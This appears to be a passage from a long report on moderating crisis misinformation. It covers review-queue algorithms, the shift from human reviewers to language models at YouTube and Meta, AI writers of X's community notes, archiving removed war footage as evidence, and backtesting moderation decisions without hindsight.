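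2. It estimates the loss per period if nobody reviews the post. This is the smaller of *pS* and (1 − *p*)*R*, the two losses from the removal formula, measured here per period instead of per view.
3. It multiplies this loss, *r*, by the number of periods for which the post will have an audience, *ℓ*. The product is the harm that an immediate, correct review would prevent on average.
4. It compares the product with the congestion that another post would cause. The post joins the queue only if *β* × *r* × *ℓ* is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
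5. To choose the next post for review, it multiplies the number waiting in each type by the speed at which people can review that type. Reviewers take the oldest post from the type with the largest product.

The multiplier *β* is 1/√(*Kℓ*<sub>max</sub>), where *K* is the number of post types and *ℓ*<sub>max</sub> is the longest life of any type, in periods. If the invented flood produces four types of post, a period lasts 12 seconds, and the longest life is 10,000 periods (about 33 hours), then *β* is 1/200.

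| Type of post | Loss per period without review | Life in periods | Loss over its life | A new post joins if no more than this many wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the dam is failing | 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30 |
| Calls to attack looters | 0.8 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 18 |
| Videos of flood damage | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Insults | 0.05 | 1,200 | 60 | 0 |

At most 57 posts can wait at once, compared with 1,200 under the fixed thresholds. At 100 reviews an hour, reviewers can clear 57 posts in about 34 minutes. All other posts keep the software's provisional decision, which may be wrong, but they don't delay the review of more important posts.

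The order of review depends partly on how quickly reviewers can judge each type of post. If a reviewer can judge 60 calls to violence an hour but only 10 claims about the dam, then 18 waiting calls score 1,080 (18 × 60) and 30 waiting claims score 300 (30 × 10). Reviewers therefore work on the calls until fewer than five are left. When both queues are full, this rule favours the type of post for which a minute of reviewing prevents the most harm.

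The limits depend on the unit in which the platform measures harm. Doubling every loss in the table would double every limit, so a platform would have to tune the multiplier on past surges. The algorithm also assumes that a post does the same harm in every period of its life. A flood warning does most of its good or harm in the first hour, and BACID doesn't move it up the queue as that hour runs out.

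### What the guarantee covers

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with two simpler policies, an AI-only policy that sends no posts to human review and a human-only policy that sends all of them. They measure each policy's regret, which is its average loss per period beyond that of an ideal benchmark with the same reviewers but no queue delays.

The AI-only and human-only policies both fail in a small example. One post arrives in every period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The benchmark reviews half the posts and loses *rℓ*/2 per period. The AI-only policy loses *rℓ*, so its regret is *rℓ*/2. Under the human-only policy, the queue grows until posts lose their audience before anyone reviews them. Over a long enough run, its regret is at least *rℓ*/6.

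Both figures grow in proportion to a post's lifetime, whereas BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. The exact bound is a constant times *w*√(*Kℓ*<sub>max</sub>) + *K*, where *w* is the longest period over which the benchmark can use later reviewers for earlier posts. If posts keep their audience four times as long, the regret of the AI-only policy in the example quadruples, while the main term of BACID's bound doubles. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy with fixed rules can improve on this square-root growth in every setting.

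A policy with low regret can still make many mistakes, because regret is measured against a benchmark policy that is also short of reviewers. In the flood, even a perfect policy would leave 200 of every 300 posts to the software.

In simulations, BACID did much better than its bound. Lykouris and Weng ran it for 500,000 periods with two types of post. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeated. Even the full team could review at most 0.45 posts per period, while 0.6 arrived. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for every post lifetime they tried, from 50 to 500 periods. Five other policies did much worse, including one that used the arrival rates and the number of reviewers but not the number of posts waiting.

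A platform therefore needs to watch the queue itself, because even a good forecast of the workload isn't enough. But the simulations used invented posts and varied only the number of reviewers over time, so they didn't test a sudden surge of new posts, although the theory allows for one.

### Learning about new kinds of post

BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be, but in a crisis nobody may have reviewed that type before. An obvious remedy is to use optimistic estimates of the value of reviewing unfamiliar posts, so that more of them join the queue and the software learns from the reviewers' decisions.

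Lykouris and Weng show that the optimistic version can fail completely. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the videos have a much shorter life. The queue of texts is always longer, so reviewers never reach a video. The software then has no evidence against the videos and leaves them all up. In a simulation over 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no posts of the mostly harmful type.

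The proposed solution is a separate queue for types of post for which the software's estimates are still uncertain. This queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. In the same simulation, this version soon identified the neglected type as mostly harmful. A further version groups posts that take about the same time to review, because a real platform has far too many types to give each its own queue.

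A platform could use the same idea when AI-generated videos of a bursting dam first appear in the invented flood. Reviewing one video early may prevent hundreds of later mistakes, even if that video has only twelve viewers. The learning versions still assume that each type stays equally harmful over time, which is often untrue in a crisis. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) addresses this problem by modeling software whose reliability drifts while the experts who could correct it are overloaded. It derives rules that switch at set thresholds and examines whether conditions can become so bad that no policy keeps the system safe.

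### When reviewers don't know the truth either

All versions of BACID assume that reviewers discover the true harm of a post when they look at it. A trained reviewer may come close to doing so when a post shows a severed limb or contains a racial slur, but can't determine the true harm of the dam video just by looking at it.

In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and software, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) note that people's judgments can differ from the ground truth because of their background knowledge, experience or biases. They also cite moderation as an example of a task where the message alone may not provide enough context. If the software learns from a wrong decision, it can repeat the error on other posts.

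To adapt BACID, a platform could multiply the value of a review by the chance that it establishes whether the claim is true. If a reviewer who only looks at the post has a 10% chance of establishing whether the dam is failing, the expected benefit falls from 6,000 to 600, and the queue limit for such claims falls from 30 to 3. Reviewers would then spend their time on posts they can judge.

People can raise that chance if they have information beyond the post. In the invented valley, residents might say that the dam is "singing" when water runs over the spillway. A reviewer who speaks the dialect would know this is a routine remark. Someone who grew up there may recognise the access road, or remember that the operator tests the siren on Tuesdays. An escalation team can call the operator, the fire brigade or a trusted partner to get information that isn't online yet.

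Reviewers also need the authority to choose a milder action than removal, such as labeling the dam video and setting a time for the next check. If they can only remove or keep the video, they have to guess whether it is accurate.

All of this depends on a person seeing the post. None of the nine reports about the Haifa video led to human review before the Oversight Board chose the case, and software rejected the Al-Shifa user's appeal without human review.

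### An order for escalation

BACID treats each post as a separate problem, but in a crisis, hundreds of posts may depend on the same fact. One call to the dam's operator could settle 200 of them. It therefore makes sense to queue questions as well as posts, and to attach every copy and version of a claim to the question it depends on.

The platform can rank queued posts by how many people each is likely to reach before the next check, how much harm a wrong decision would do, what share of that harm a later correction couldn't undo, and how likely a review is to settle the case. Multiplying these four estimates and dividing by the minutes a review takes gives the harm each minute of review might prevent. All the figures below are invented.

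| Entry in the queue | Views in the next hour | Loss per view | Share that can't be undone | Chance of settling it | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dam failing? (200 posts) | 60,000 | 0.67 | 90% | 50% | 20 | 900 |
| Call to attack "looters" at a named address | 2,000 | 0.4 | 90% | 95% | 1 | 680 |
| Fire brigade update that software removed as spam | 3,000 | 0.5 | 60% | 95% | 2 | 430 |
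| Viral video of looting, place unknown | 40,000 | 0.2 | 30% | 5% | 10 | 12 |
| Insult under a weather report | 200 | 0.1 | 20% | 95% | 1 | 4 |

The looting video ranks fourth, though it would rank second by virality alone, because a reviewer would probably spend ten minutes on it and learn nothing. The platform can label it unconfirmed and return to it when there is new evidence. The fire brigade's update ranks high even though it is already offline, because it loses readers every minute it stays down. Many queues would miss it because they contain only posts that are still up.

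Nobody can estimate these figures precisely at nine in the evening, and the order matters more than the totals. A platform could prepare rough values for each kind of post before the rainy season and let reviewers overrule them. Two further rules would help:

- A time limit for each question. If the operator hasn't answered after 20 minutes, the team applies the mildest measure that seems adequate, notes when to try again and moves on.
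- A small reserve for random checks. Five of every 100 reviews could go to posts chosen by chance, including ones with low scores and ones in minority languages. Otherwise nobody would notice if the software had misjudged a whole group of posts.

### The spring without reviewers

In March 2020, the pandemic emptied the offices where many reviewers worked. This created a rough natural experiment in moderation with far fewer people.

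YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. Its published figures show about 6.1 million removals, 166,000 appeals and 41,000 reinstated videos in the first quarter of 2020, then about 11.4 million removals, 325,000 appeals and 160,000 reinstatements in the second. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore rose from about a quarter to about half. Appeals grew roughly in step with removals, so the rise doesn't seem to come from users becoming more willing to appeal. A larger share of the removals were probably mistakes that a person could recognise.

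The figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because they also reflect YouTube's choice to err towards safety and the many posts about a new disease that its classifiers hadn't been trained on. Under a different policy, the same shortage could have meant that more posts were wrongly left up. Facebook, for example, reported that it had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury that spring because it had fewer people to review them.

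In September 2020, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers. The company still valued the speed of its software but said that people were better at finer distinctions, such as those involving hate speech or medical misinformation. The software continued to do much of the moderation.

### Language models take over the queue

The current reduction in reviewers is deliberate. In May 2025, Meta was already relying more on AI to help enforce its rules, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it planned to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and depend less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that supply these contractors.

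Meta says it compares each automated system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. People still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

Three months later, the timetable looked much shorter. The Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, but other outlets differ on when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives it as the situation in June 2026, and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* gives no year. The later date is more plausible, since Meta was still describing early tests of its more advanced systems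 in March 2026.

The accounts also differ on Meta's target. Hutchinson writes that AI will handle 90% of review tasks by the end of 2026, while The Decoder and heise limit this to certain types of content. Because some reviews take much longer than others, neither version means that 90% of the staff will lose their jobs, although Hutchinson's headline suggests it.

Meta says that in its tests the language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It repeated the claim in November, after employees had described the change to the Guardian as "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, says that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee who looked for colleagues to discuss a problem with found that their teams no longer existed. Employees also said that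 the models miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

Earlier, an insider quoted by The Decoder objected that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise also mentions complaints that Meta lacked adequate performance measures. Meta rejects these complaints and disputes that it is making the change to save money, although the reported savings amount to billions of dollars a year.

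These employees may see a disproportionate share of failures, since people have little reason to call a colleague about a correct decision. Meta has an interest in presenting the change as a success. The dispute would be easier to settle if the company published its tests.

The reduction could also affect the models' training, which has relied on past decisions by human reviewers, including, according to heise, decisions on appeals. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train the models on or check them against. Lykouris and Weng's example of the unreviewed videos shows what can happen when nobody reviews a new kind of post.

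### What average accuracy says about a crisis

Meta's 13% reduction in mistakes is an average over many decisions, few of which concern a crisis on a normal day, so a model could achieve it while judging crisis posts worse than people do. Suppose a test has 10,000 posts, 100 of them from a crisis. People misjudge 10% of the ordinary posts and 20% of the crisis posts, which makes 1,010 mistakes. A model with 13% fewer makes 879. It could misjudge 60 of the crisis posts, three times as many as people did, and still reach that total by misjudging only about 8% of the ordinary ones.

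If half of the 10,000 posts then came from a crisis and all the error rates stayed the same, human reviewers would make 1,500 mistakes and the model about 3,400. There is no evidence that Meta's models are this bad in a crisis, but the published average doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't distinguish between languages. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that cuts to Meta's safety teams can become a matter of public safety in the Global South.

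In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues see possible benefits in Meta's approach, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they also say that Meta must guard against bias and invented facts, and make sure its safeguards keep up with fast-moving crises. They ask the company to publish its results for different cultures and conflict zones.

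Comparing a model with a rested reviewer may understate the model's usefulness, however, because in a surge most posts would otherwise get no review. Contractors cannot supply extra reviewers in whatever language is needed in the middle of the night. Meta says its new systems can add capacity in any language as needed, and that they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before.

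Suppose that on the 300 difficult posts arriving each hour, the old classifier is wrong 40% of the time, a language model 20% and a person 15%. The results would be:

| Who decides | Mistakes per hour |
|---|---|
| People review 100, the old classifier decides 200 | 95 |
| The language model decides all 300 | 60 |
| People review 100, the language model decides 200 | 55 |

The language model prevents most of the harm caused by the queue, even though it is less accurate than a person. Keeping human reviewers alongside it prevents only five more mistakes an hour if they get 100 posts chosen at random. They help more if they get posts where human judgment adds something, such as a remark in dialect or a question that takes a phone call to answer.

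A platform can add computing capacity within minutes, but it can't find, hire and train twenty speakers of a local dialect on the night of a flood. This is a reason to cut routine reviewing before local expertise. The platform could keep some former reviewers on a paid reserve list and have them judge a few dozen posts every month, so that they still know the rules when a crisis begins.

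## Correcting decisions as evidence arrives

Even a reviewer who grew up in the valley can judge the invented dam video only on the evidence available at twenty past nine, and there may be much more by ten. The first decision on a crisis post should therefore be provisional. Users can often appeal, but they may not notice the decision, may have no working connection or may be busy evacuating, so the platform also needs its own triggers for reviewing the decision again.

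### A record that someone can reopen

A useful record gives the action, the evidence behind it, what is still unknown and the time of the next check. For the invented dam video, it might grow like this:

| Time | Evidence | Decision | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | The towers and road match the named dam; nobody knows whether it is failing | Label the claim as unconfirmed | 9:40 |
| 9:40 | The river gauge is rising, which fits both a breach and a deliberate release | Keep the label; ask the police at the first bridge | 9:55 |
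| 9:50 | The duty engineer calls: the operator is releasing water and the dam is sound | Change the label to the operator's statement, with the time | 10:20 |
| 10:15 | The fire brigade orders people out of the lower town because the released water is flooding it | Replace the label with the evacuation order | 10:30 |

The platform reopens the case when the engineer calls, five minutes before the scheduled check. The fire brigade's order then supersedes the correction. The caption was wrong about the dam, but its advice to leave turned out to be right for part of the town. If the platform had removed the video at 9:50 and closed the case, it would have had no reason to look again at 10:15.

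Recording the evidence also helps people find mistakes. An outside analyst could challenge the Associated Press's first analysis of the al-Ahli explosion within hours because the agency had shown which footage it relied on. If the engineer in the example turns out to have read the wrong gauge, the platform can search for every decision that depends on that call.

Checks for new evidence should be frequent at first and become rarer as the audience shrinks. Evidence that arrives at a random moment between two checks goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval. Suppose the dam video gets 20,000 views an hour and each view under the "unconfirmed" label has an expected loss of 0.50, as in the earlier comparison. With hourly checks, the video gets an average of 10,000 views between the evidence arriving and the next check, for an expected loss of 5,000. With checks every 15 minutes, the expected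 loss is 1,250. Once the video slows to 1,000 views an hour, the expected loss with hourly checks is only 250.

If a check is missed, the system should alert a named person. Emergency settings can safely expire automatically, but if an "unconfirmed" label expires the same way, viewers may think that someone has confirmed the video. Leaving the label up indefinitely is no better, since in the earlier comparison a label that nobody revisited did four times as much harm as one corrected in time.

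### Copies, reach and account standing

By the time the engineer calls, other users will have reposted the video. Suppose the original will get 40% of the remaining views, exact copies 35% and edited copies 25%. Correcting only the original covers 40% of those views, and finding and correcting exact copies as well raises this to 75%.

Looser matching would find more of the edited copies, but also posts that make the opposite claim. A reviewer should therefore decide once for each combination of footage and claim, and the software should apply that decision to every post in the group. If 200 copies fall into 12 groups, the reviewer makes 12 decisions. When an entry in a matching bank has wrongly removed posts, deleting it protects only future uploads, so the platform also has to restore every post the entry took down.

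A wrongly removed post may be restored too late to be useful during the crisis. In November 2024, a Facebook user in Syria who described themselves as a journalist posted a video of a speech by a commander of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that led the offensive against Bashar al-Assad. Meta removed the video in less than 15 minutes, according to Religion Unplugged's *Oversight Board Urges Meta To Address Information Gaps After Syria Case*. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore it, along with a second user's post, in October 2025, long after Assad's government had fallen.

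Restoring a post may also leave some effects of its removal in place. CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reported that some Syrian war videos YouTube took down that year came back with an age restriction. Chris Woods, the founder of Airwars, didn't know how many playlists were permanently lost, and a playlist may be the only record that ten separate clips show the same attack.

The platform should therefore lift any limit on recommendations, cancel any strikes it issued, and release income it has held back. It shouldn't always return the post to everyone's feed. If the hypothetical flood has passed, a restored video telling people to leave tonight could frighten them again. The platform can put the video back on the author's page with a clear date and give the author's new posts their normal reach.

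The platform should tell the author why it made the correction and how to dispute it. It should also send a short notice with the new information to people who shared the video and those in the valley who watched it. A notice that the dam is sound works as an all-clear, and under the earlier calculation a wrong all-clear is much more dangerous than a wrong warning, so the notice should quote the operator or the fire brigade, give the time and say which areas it covers.

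### How X's Community Writer revises its notes

X has automated parts of this routine for its community notes. Volunteers have proposed and rated notes since 2021, and since September 2025 outside programs have been able to propose them too. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how the most productive of these programs, the Community Writer, worked from 2 to 29 June 2026. They run the system themselves at the company SpaceXAI, but the notes, ratings and code are public.

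The Community Writer picks up posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked something like "is this true?". Language models search for evidence and draft a note, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The program then has several ways to change course:

- A second attempt. If it first handled a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources.
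- Revisions. If it has proposed a note that X isn't yet displaying, it repeats the work after one hour and after three. It submits a new version only if this differs meaningfully from the old one.
- Deletion. It checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that raters are likely to reject, sometimes after only three ratings.

Human raters still decide which notes X displays, and in practice a note needs at least ten ratings.

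In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. On posts where both it and another writer had proposed a note, it was first on 60%, not counting notes that it later deleted. Compared with other AI writers only, it was first on 95%. These percentages don't measure how much earlier its notes came.

Second attempts and revisions accounted for only roughly 4% of the posts on which the program succeeded. It queued 182,143 posts for a second attempt, proposed notes on 1,117 and got 58 displayed. It considered revisions on 37,388 posts, submitted them on 1,363 and got 78 displayed. Many of these posts were probably difficult, since an earlier attempt had failed or was still waiting for approval. But looking again after a fixed time also seems to achieve little unless new evidence has arrived.

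The revisions also don't cover the most dangerous case in a crisis, a note that becomes wrong while it is on display. Suppose a note under the dam video quotes the engineer at 9:50. When the fire brigade orders the evacuation at 10:15, the Community Writer won't revise the note, because X is already displaying it. Raters would have to rate it unhelpful, or someone would have to propose another note. A note's status also locks after two weeks. Under that rule, the status of a note written on the night of the al-Ahli explosion would have locked almost four weeks before Human Rights Watch published its findings.

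The program may also start too late. Half of the posts in its largest feed appeared there more than three hours after they were posted, although a tenth appeared within nine minutes.

Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on rapidly evolving topics. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI proposal, while 42% had only AI notes. They take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Human writers may instead have missed some of those posts.

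### How long people wait for a note

The best figures on delay come from *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which examined 30,791 English-language notes on health claims written up to August 2025, just before X admitted AI writers. The median delay was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours to the first verdict from raters. If the dam video followed this pattern, its first note would appear at about 7:25 the next morning and the verdict at about 2:35 that afternoon.

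Even the 7.2-hour figure is optimistic, because it can cover only notes that got a verdict, and 87.9% never did. One in ten first notes took more than 49 hours. A verdict also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Wu and colleagues used language models to check notes that raters had found helpful, only 73% passed for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. The models may have misjudged some of the notes, but readers can also mistake fluent writing for accurate writing.

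Like crisis misinformation, health misinformation surges after events such as outbreaks and vaccine announcements. But the medians cover both quiet and busy days, and nobody seems to have published separate delays for wars or disasters. Notes could come faster during these events because more people are watching, or slower because reliable sources are scarce and the two sides of a war rarely agree.

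In a field test the following winter, Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Neither researcher works for X, though both have published with members of its notes team.

Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes on average, yet X displayed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing explains at least part of the gap. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against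 0.18.

The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a serious weakness in a war full of synthetic video. Li and Bakker also think people handle rapidly evolving events better, although they didn't test this directly. The Community Writer's later results suggest that AI can now overcome much of the late start, but it can't find facts that nobody has established yet.

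### Displaying notes sooner

Faster writing doesn't help much if a note then waits for ratings. X's main scoring model predicts each rating as

μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub>,

where μ is the overall average, *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub> is how well the rater's general viewpoint fits the note's. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score, which has to reach 0.40.

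The model pulls this score towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of no helpfulness. If *r* is a note's average rating after subtracting the other terms, and *k* is the number of ratings, the score is *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9). To reach the threshold, *r* has to be 0.76 with ten ratings, but only 0.47 with fifty. This stops a few friends from promoting a bad note, but a good note about a remote valley may take all night to get fifty ratings.

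*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes displaying a note once its support is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already displayed. The rule compares notes on eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side of the political divide, so a note with more support than an earlier one but also more opposition wouldn't count as stronger. The note must also still pass after one more strongly negative rating, and no rejected note may be equally strong on all eight measures.

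Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have displayed 35,945 notes that X didn't. On notes that both systems displayed, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean is much higher because X's slowest decisions took so long. Randomly chosen raters found the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X displayed.

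Early support for a note may not last. Of the additional notes that the rule displayed before their status locked, 34.1% no longer met its standard on the ratings available at the time of the lock. They would stay up unless X checked them again. Five established accounts working together could also promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%, although a single hostile account would find it much harder to suppress a note. A replay can't show how displaying a note earlier would change later ratings. In a crisis, the rule would be safer if X visibly marked these notes "provisional" and checked them often.

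A note can limit a post's spread much more if it appears earlier. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement, and Miller and colleagues cite a study in which a note reduced later reposts by 46%. Together, these figures imply that a note reduces a post's total spread by about 9%. If the note appeared halfway through the engagement, the reduction would be 23%. These estimates are rough because the studies measured different things.

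### The Syrian videos

A platform can restore a removed video only if it still has a copy. The war in Syria shows what can happen otherwise. Journalists and investigators couldn't reach much of the country, so residents filmed air strikes, executions and chemical attacks and put the videos on YouTube. In 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist material, and the software also flagged footage documenting abuses.

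In a 2019 report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and WITNESS, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues counted at least 206,077 videos documenting violations that had become unavailable on YouTube since 2011, including 381 of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. Syrian Archive, which saves such footage, could count the losses by comparing its copies with what was still online. By June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos it had saved (21%) were no longer available. That figure includes videos that their owners had deleted or made private, so it isn't an error rate.

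Platforms later restored much of the material they had removed. Mnemonic, Syrian Archive's parent organisation, helped to restore 650,357 items across several platforms, according to Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable*. That is more than the number still missing in 2020, which excludes restored videos. The scale of the restoration suggests that a very large number of the removals were mistakes.

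Some account owners can't appeal a removal because they have died. The channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, disappeared in 2017. AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that it couldn't be restored because the Islamic State group had executed him three years earlier for documenting its rule. A platform that waits for the owner to complain will lose some of the most important footage, so rights groups and relatives also need a way to request a review.

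Similar removals happened in Ukraine. Two weeks into the full-scale war, YouTube had taken down more than 15,000 videos, according to *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions*. YouTube may have had good reason to remove many of them, but a video can be both dangerous propaganda and evidence against the people who made it.

### Preserving footage for investigators and courts

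Courts use such footage as evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings from social media. The same year, a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh to life in prison for taking part in the filmed execution of seven captured Syrian soldiers. The killings took place in May 2012, but Swedish authorities did not investigate him until 2016. A platform that deletes its copy of a video after a few months may destroy evidence years before anyone opens a case.

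How investigators can get removed material depends on who they are:

| Who is asking | Usual route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| National police and prosecutors | A warrant, subpoena or court order | They have to know that the post existed |
| International courts and UN investigators | A request through a cooperating country, or voluntary disclosure | They can't compel the company themselves |
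| Journalists and rights groups | Asking the platform to put the post back online | They can't normally get a private copy |

Human Rights Watch described these routes in 2020, and its *When War Crimes Evidence Disappears* (2022) found that international investigators still lacked the power to compel disclosure. American law is another obstacle. In 2020, Gambia asked Facebook for removed posts by Myanmar officials to use in its genocide case against Myanmar. Facebook opposed the request, citing the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' communications. Later that year, Facebook said it had lawfully given preserved data to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, so voluntary cooperation is possible.

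In 2023, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a protocol on preserving and sharing evidence of atrocities, after a case about a video of captured Armenian soldiers. Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023) committed the company to a consistent approach and said it was finalising a way to keep such material for longer. But Meta offered the Board only a confidential briefing and was still considering whether to publish the protocol. Without published criteria and retention periods, investigators can't tell how soon they need to request material.

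Preserving war footage also creates dangers, because an archive may contain the faces of prisoners, the names of witnesses and the places where people filmed. A government could demand access to find its critics, or someone could break in. Human Rights Watch proposes an independent body that would work like a restricted research library, with narrow rules about what it keeps and who may see it. One model is the American system for images of child sexual abuse, in which companies send copies to a specialised centre. But that centre has sometimes stored material that didn't meet the definition and wrongly notified the police. Mistakes would be even more likely with war footage, because its meaning often depends on who posted it and why.

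Saving everything indefinitely would therefore be too risky. A platform could keep an encrypted original of removed footage that may show a serious crime, along with its upload time, caption and moderation history. A digital fingerprint and a signed timestamp would let a court check that nobody had altered the file. The platform could store the uploader's identity separately, log everyone who opens it, and set a deletion date that an independent body can extend. Unless the witness agrees, the archive shouldn't include any location they shared privately to verify the footage.

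Removing a post from public view isn't always necessary. Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* suggests leaving some posts accessible only to people who have the exact web address. This would let investigators still see the footage, though it offers little protection to a prisoner whose face is recognisable.

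## Testing and auditing a system that acts under time pressure

The dated records that let a platform correct a decision also let people judge it afterwards. Anyone judging it needs to ask separately whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence then available and whether it turned out to be right.

At twenty past nine in the invented flood, the platform labels the dam video as unconfirmed because it estimates that no other measure has a lower expected loss. In a different ending, the engineer never calls, the dam gives way at ten, and a few people who read the label have stayed at home to wait for confirmation. The video would have saved more people without the label, but the decision to add it was still reasonable. Conversely, if the dam holds, a platform that deleted the video only because a detector flagged it will look right by luck.

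A single outcome is weak evidence of a decision's quality, but many outcomes together are much stronger evidence. If 200 of the 300 similar warnings in the earlier example prove true, instead of the expected 100 or so, the platform's probability estimates were badly off, even if every decision followed logically from them.

Whether a decision was reasonable also depends on the action the platform chose. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a detector score can justify reviewing something sooner, yet be far too weak to support a public accusation. Evidence the platform could easily have obtained should count too. If the dam operator's number was on file and nobody called it, the lack of evidence does little to excuse the decision.

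### Building a backtest

A backtest runs the system on a past event using only the evidence that was available at each moment. It can address both questions for thousands of posts, if the archive is good enough.

The archive has to include the posts the platform removed, or the test will contain only what the old system let through. Each post needs its original text and media, every later edit, and a view count taken every few minutes. Each piece of evidence needs the earliest time the system could have known it. In the invented flood, the engineer might read the gauge at 9:45, ring the platform at 9:50 and publish a statement at 10:05. Software that only reads the web shouldn't get the information before 10:05.

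*CruxBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, has useful rules for recording when evidence became public. All questions that depend on the same event get the same timestamp, which is the earliest time the evidence plausibly became public. The record also shows whether a source states the time or someone inferred it from a usual release hour. The person or model assigning the time can treat an outcome as already impossible only if they justify this without hindsight.

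The test then replays posts and evidence in order. After each new item, the system can choose a measure, and it can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question about the facts. For a fast-moving event, sensible times to score it are 15 minutes, two hours and 24 hours after a post appears. The right answers for the dam video, posted at nine, might be:

| Time | Is the dam failing? | Should people in the lower town leave? |
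|---|---|---|
| 9:15 p.m. | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 11:00 p.m. | No, the operator is releasing water | Yes, the fire brigade has ordered it |
| 9:00 p.m. the next day | No, an inspection found no damage | No, the order ended at noon |

A system that answers "no" to the first question at 9:15 gets no credit for it, although the answer later proves right.

Scoring a system at only one of these times would reward bad behavior. Suppose the evidence settles 10 of 100 claims within 15 minutes, 45 within two hours and 80 within a day. A system that always answered "insufficient evidence" would score 90% at 15 minutes, 55% at two hours and 20% after a day. It's therefore best to report results for settled and unsettled claims separately at each time.

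Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a benchmark with a stated reference time for every label. It contains 1,913 claims that language models made when answering questions about misleading posts in Japan. Annotators found too little information to judge 29.2% of the claims, although nearly every claim came with pages to check. The true share may be higher, because one annotator's "supported" or "refuted" label overrode two others' judgment that the evidence was insufficient.

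All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question than on side details, but the overall scores did not show this gap. A backtest of the flood should likewise score central claims, such as "the dam is failing", separately from side details, such as "it has rained for days".

A backtest can't show how the system's actions would have changed events. If the system had hidden the dam video at 9:05, the farmer might never have replied that the dam was still standing. Backtests are therefore more reliable for comparing judgments than for predicting how far a post would have spread.

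### How hindsight inflates scores

Facebook used to remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, but allowed them again in May 2021 as the idea began to attract serious attention. A model tested on the claim today may judge it using the evidence available in 2020, or using what it learned in training about how the debate developed. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much a model's score can rise from such recalled knowledge and from evidence published after a claim.

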